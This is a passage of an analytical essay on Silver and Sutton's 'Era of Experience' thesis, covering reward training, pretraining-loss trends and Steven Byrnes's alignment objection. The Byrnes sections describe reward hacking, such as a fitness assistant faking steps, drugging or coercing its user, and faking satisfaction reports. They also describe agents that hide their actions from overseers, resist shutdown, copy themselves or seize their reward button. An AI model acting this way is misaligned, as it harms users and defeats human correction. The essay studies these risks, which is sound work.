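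*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the ability must have been in the model already. Shao and colleagues argue that training strengthened the model's useful habit, learned in pretraining, of working through problems in the style of computer code. Random rewards did not bring similar gains in other model families, such as Llama. An experiment on Qwen alone can therefore lead researchers to badly overestimate what the reward contributed, but the result doesn't show that rewards never teach a model anything.

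There are good replies to the argument from many tries. With enough tries, a model that gives every token some probability will eventually write anything, including a correct proof of any theorem, but nobody would say it already knows all those proofs. Going from getting an answer once in 256 tries to getting it nearly every time is a large part of what we normally mean by learning. *ProRL* (2025) also reports that longer training on more varied tasks produced models that solved some problems the original model never solved, however many tries it had.

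Reliability matters even more in long tasks. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish 13% of the time. Training may not have taught the model any new steps, yet it can now sometimes complete a task that it almost never could before.

Comparisons of commercial models suggest that reward training greatly improves capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about o1, an earlier reasoning model that did far better than GPT-4o on mathematics and science problems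 without using much more computation in training. Its developers had trained it, partly with rewards, to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, which the group attributes to reasoning models.

Not everyone who builds these models describes them this way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. These descriptions are compatible with the comparison of GPT-4o and o3, because a model may need both kinds of training, in which case it makes little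 sense to ask which one produced the ability. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward alone is enough, unless everything the model learned from human text counts as innate knowledge.

Reward training may also be hard to scale. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that letting a model think 100 times longer when it answers typically brings as much improvement as a 10,000-fold increase in the computation spent on reward training. Such large increases in training computation were practical at first because developers had started from a very low base, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. Reward training is inefficient partly because a model that writes 10,000 tokens and then learns only whether its answer was right gets at most one bit of information, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction at every token.

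Silver and Sutton would answer that developers have neglected the methods designed for this problem, such as value functions that give feedback before a task ends. They may be right, but their forecast then depends on better algorithms as well as more experience.

### Is progress from human data slowing?

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", because developers had used up most of the good data or soon would. This can be checked for one company, OpenAI, which published figures for the *pretraining loss* of its models in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reward training. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69.

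Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for the evaluator METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gives the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

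The older evidence supports Silver and Sutton. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from the figures that GPT-5.2 was hardly better pretrained than GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. He attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same change. OpenAI increased pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then only another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it soon retired.

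But pretraining sped up again in 2026, which should not have happened if it had slowed because human data was running out. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of research all at once. If so, the slowdown came from one company's engineering trouble rather than a limit on what models can learn from human data.

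Developers can also get more out of data without finding more of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Some of the improvement in the data came from gathering more of the web, and some from better ways of extracting and filtering the text.

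The figures are uncertain because the sample of code was small, and Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the sudden change is an artefact of measurement. They also don't show what the newer models trained on. If much of it was text that reward-trained models had written and a computer had checked, the newer models were partly learning from experience. Still, Silver and Sutton's forecast has been less accurate than their description. They were right that reward would drive progress in reasoning, but a year and a half later there is no sign that prediction has stopped improving.

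### Money on experience

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. A blog post, *Era of Experience* (2026), puts its first funding round at around $1 billion, the largest ever for a European startup. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and wants to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games. The six people it has hired as "cofounders" include DeepMind veterans. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the company has chosen Google Cloud to supply the computing power for building what it calls "superlearners".

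Sutton presented the essay's ideas in his first large public talk after winning the Turing Award (Amii, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, 2025). He and Khurram Javed are now pursuing a similar approach at Oak Lab.

These companies could provide better evidence about the 2021 hypothesis than language models can. The most informative result would be an agent that started with little or no human text, learned from reward in a rich environment, and became good at things its designers had not trained it to do. AlphaZero learned without human games, but it learned only to play board games. A system that started from a large language model would be less informative, however well it did, because we couldn't tell how much of its ability came from human text.

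### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from agents of this kind. But Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that their plan for steering such agents would fail:

1. An agent can raise any reward of this kind in ways that nobody wanted.
2. A planning agent chooses plans by its learned value function, which can come apart from the reward when a plan is unlike anything it has tried.
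3. Developers currently deal with both problems by watching the agent, switching it off and changing its training. An agent that plans well enough will expect this and plan around it.
4. Letting users' feedback choose between reward functions doesn't help if every function on offer has these problems.

Getting reward in unwanted ways is called *specification gaming*, or reward hacking. If the fitness assistant's reward depends on the steps that a tracker records, the assistant could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If this adds 100,000 steps a day, the plan earns a reward of 50 under the corrected weights, compared with 4 for short walks and earlier nights. The user would complain, and the system could lower the weight on steps, but the weight would have to fall below about 0.03, where steps would hardly count, before honest walking earned more reward. A more powerful assistant could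 also drug the user to increase her sleep, or force her to exercise. If her satisfaction is part of the reward, it could force her to report that she is satisfied.

Like Turner, Byrnes uses the example of people who turn down addictive drugs to show that learned values can differ from reward. An agent might likewise come to value something its designers never rewarded. If it then copies itself to another computer or rewrites its reward function, any correction comes too late.

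On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver argued that a system making paperclips will change course as soon as they start to upset people, if its overall goal is to support human well-being and it recognises signs of distress. Silver added that this needs an enormous amount of research, and the essay says that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed. Byrnes replies that a good planner treats the prospect of correction like any other obstacle, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch. An agent that expects people to switch it off when they become unhappy has a reason to hide what it is doing until they can no longer stop it.

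This is a strong objection to the mechanism Silver and Sutton describe, because the user's feedback is another signal the agent can influence. It is weaker as a prediction about every possible reward. Byrnes thinks that some reward function would probably produce a capable and compassionate agent, since something similar works in human brains, but that nobody yet knows what that function is. Byrnes also accepts that limiting rewards to the next hour or so would reduce the danger. That limit would also remove the long-term planning Silver and Sutton want.

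A commenter on Byrnes's post gives the best reply, arguing that developers will have to solve much of this problem just to make their systems useful. An AI researcher that games its reward will write papers that look convincing but are wrong, and programs that pass their tests but don't work. AlphaZero became superhuman partly because nobody can cheat at Go. If rewards in the real world are easy to cheat, agents will get stuck cheating before they become dangerous, and what developers learn from fixing this will also help them specify what people value.

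Byrnes responds with the example of a reward button. Suppose someone tells an agent to earn a billion dollars, and presses the button only after the money has been in the bank for a while and somebody has checked where it came from. That reward is hard to cheat, so the agent could become very capable. But it would want the button pressed, much as an addict wants the next dose, and it would behave well only until it could seize the button. So a developer can solve the problem well enough to make money without making the agent care about people.

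In the same exchange, Byrnes described the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 as a minor problem that companies would fix very soon. But in 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute still found that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat, so the commenter was right that such behaviour is hard to remove. The commenter had also hoped that it would hold capabilities back, but models became much more capable in the same period. Developers seem able to make agents useful without making them honest, and Byrnes's argument depends on this.

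Today's models differ somewhat from the agents Byrnes had in mind, because they begin by imitating human text. Byrnes thinks this is why they mostly behave decently. Companies that start from reward and experience would give up that advantage. Limits on pretraining could have a similar effect. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in a response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic warns a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reward training, which has alignment problems of its own.

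### Whose heart rate is it?

Grounding connects the reward to the world, so the agent would no longer depend on somebody's opinion of its actions. It does not address the enactivists' question of how the world affects the agent itself. If the user's resting heart rate rises from 60 to 90, she may be seriously ill, but the assistant only receives a lower reward and otherwise runs exactly as before.

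A signal can be grounded without tracking anything the system needs, even in a living thing. When *E. coli* swims towards a chemical it can't metabolise, its receptors are measuring a real concentration. Silver and Sutton's proposal requires only that the reward be measured accurately, so it doesn't rule out signals like this one.

Some signals on their list, such as income and energy consumption, could be about the agent itself. Suppose an assistant had to pay for its own electricity out of what it earned. A reward for income would then be grounded and would also track something the assistant needed to keep running, because its earnings would pay for its computation. No programmer invented a computer's need for electricity, whereas the simulated animal died only because a line in a program ended the episode. This would bring the assistant closer to the enactivists' standard. However, its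 weights would survive on a disk after the power went off, so it might lie dormant like a bacterial spore rather than die like a starving animal.

The two-level scheme makes it harder to call the agent's goals its own, because the user can change what counts as success whenever she is dissatisfied. A bacterium's needs don't depend on whether an observer is satisfied. Silver and Sutton want an agent that pursues whatever its user wants, so they have little reason to give it needs that might conflict with hers.

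It would also be hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it had such needs. If Byrnes is right, an agent that plans well enough will resist being switched off whatever its goal is, so resistance that looks like an animal's struggle to stay alive would not show that a machine has something to lose. A fitness assistant might resist only because it can't lower anyone's heart rate once it is off.
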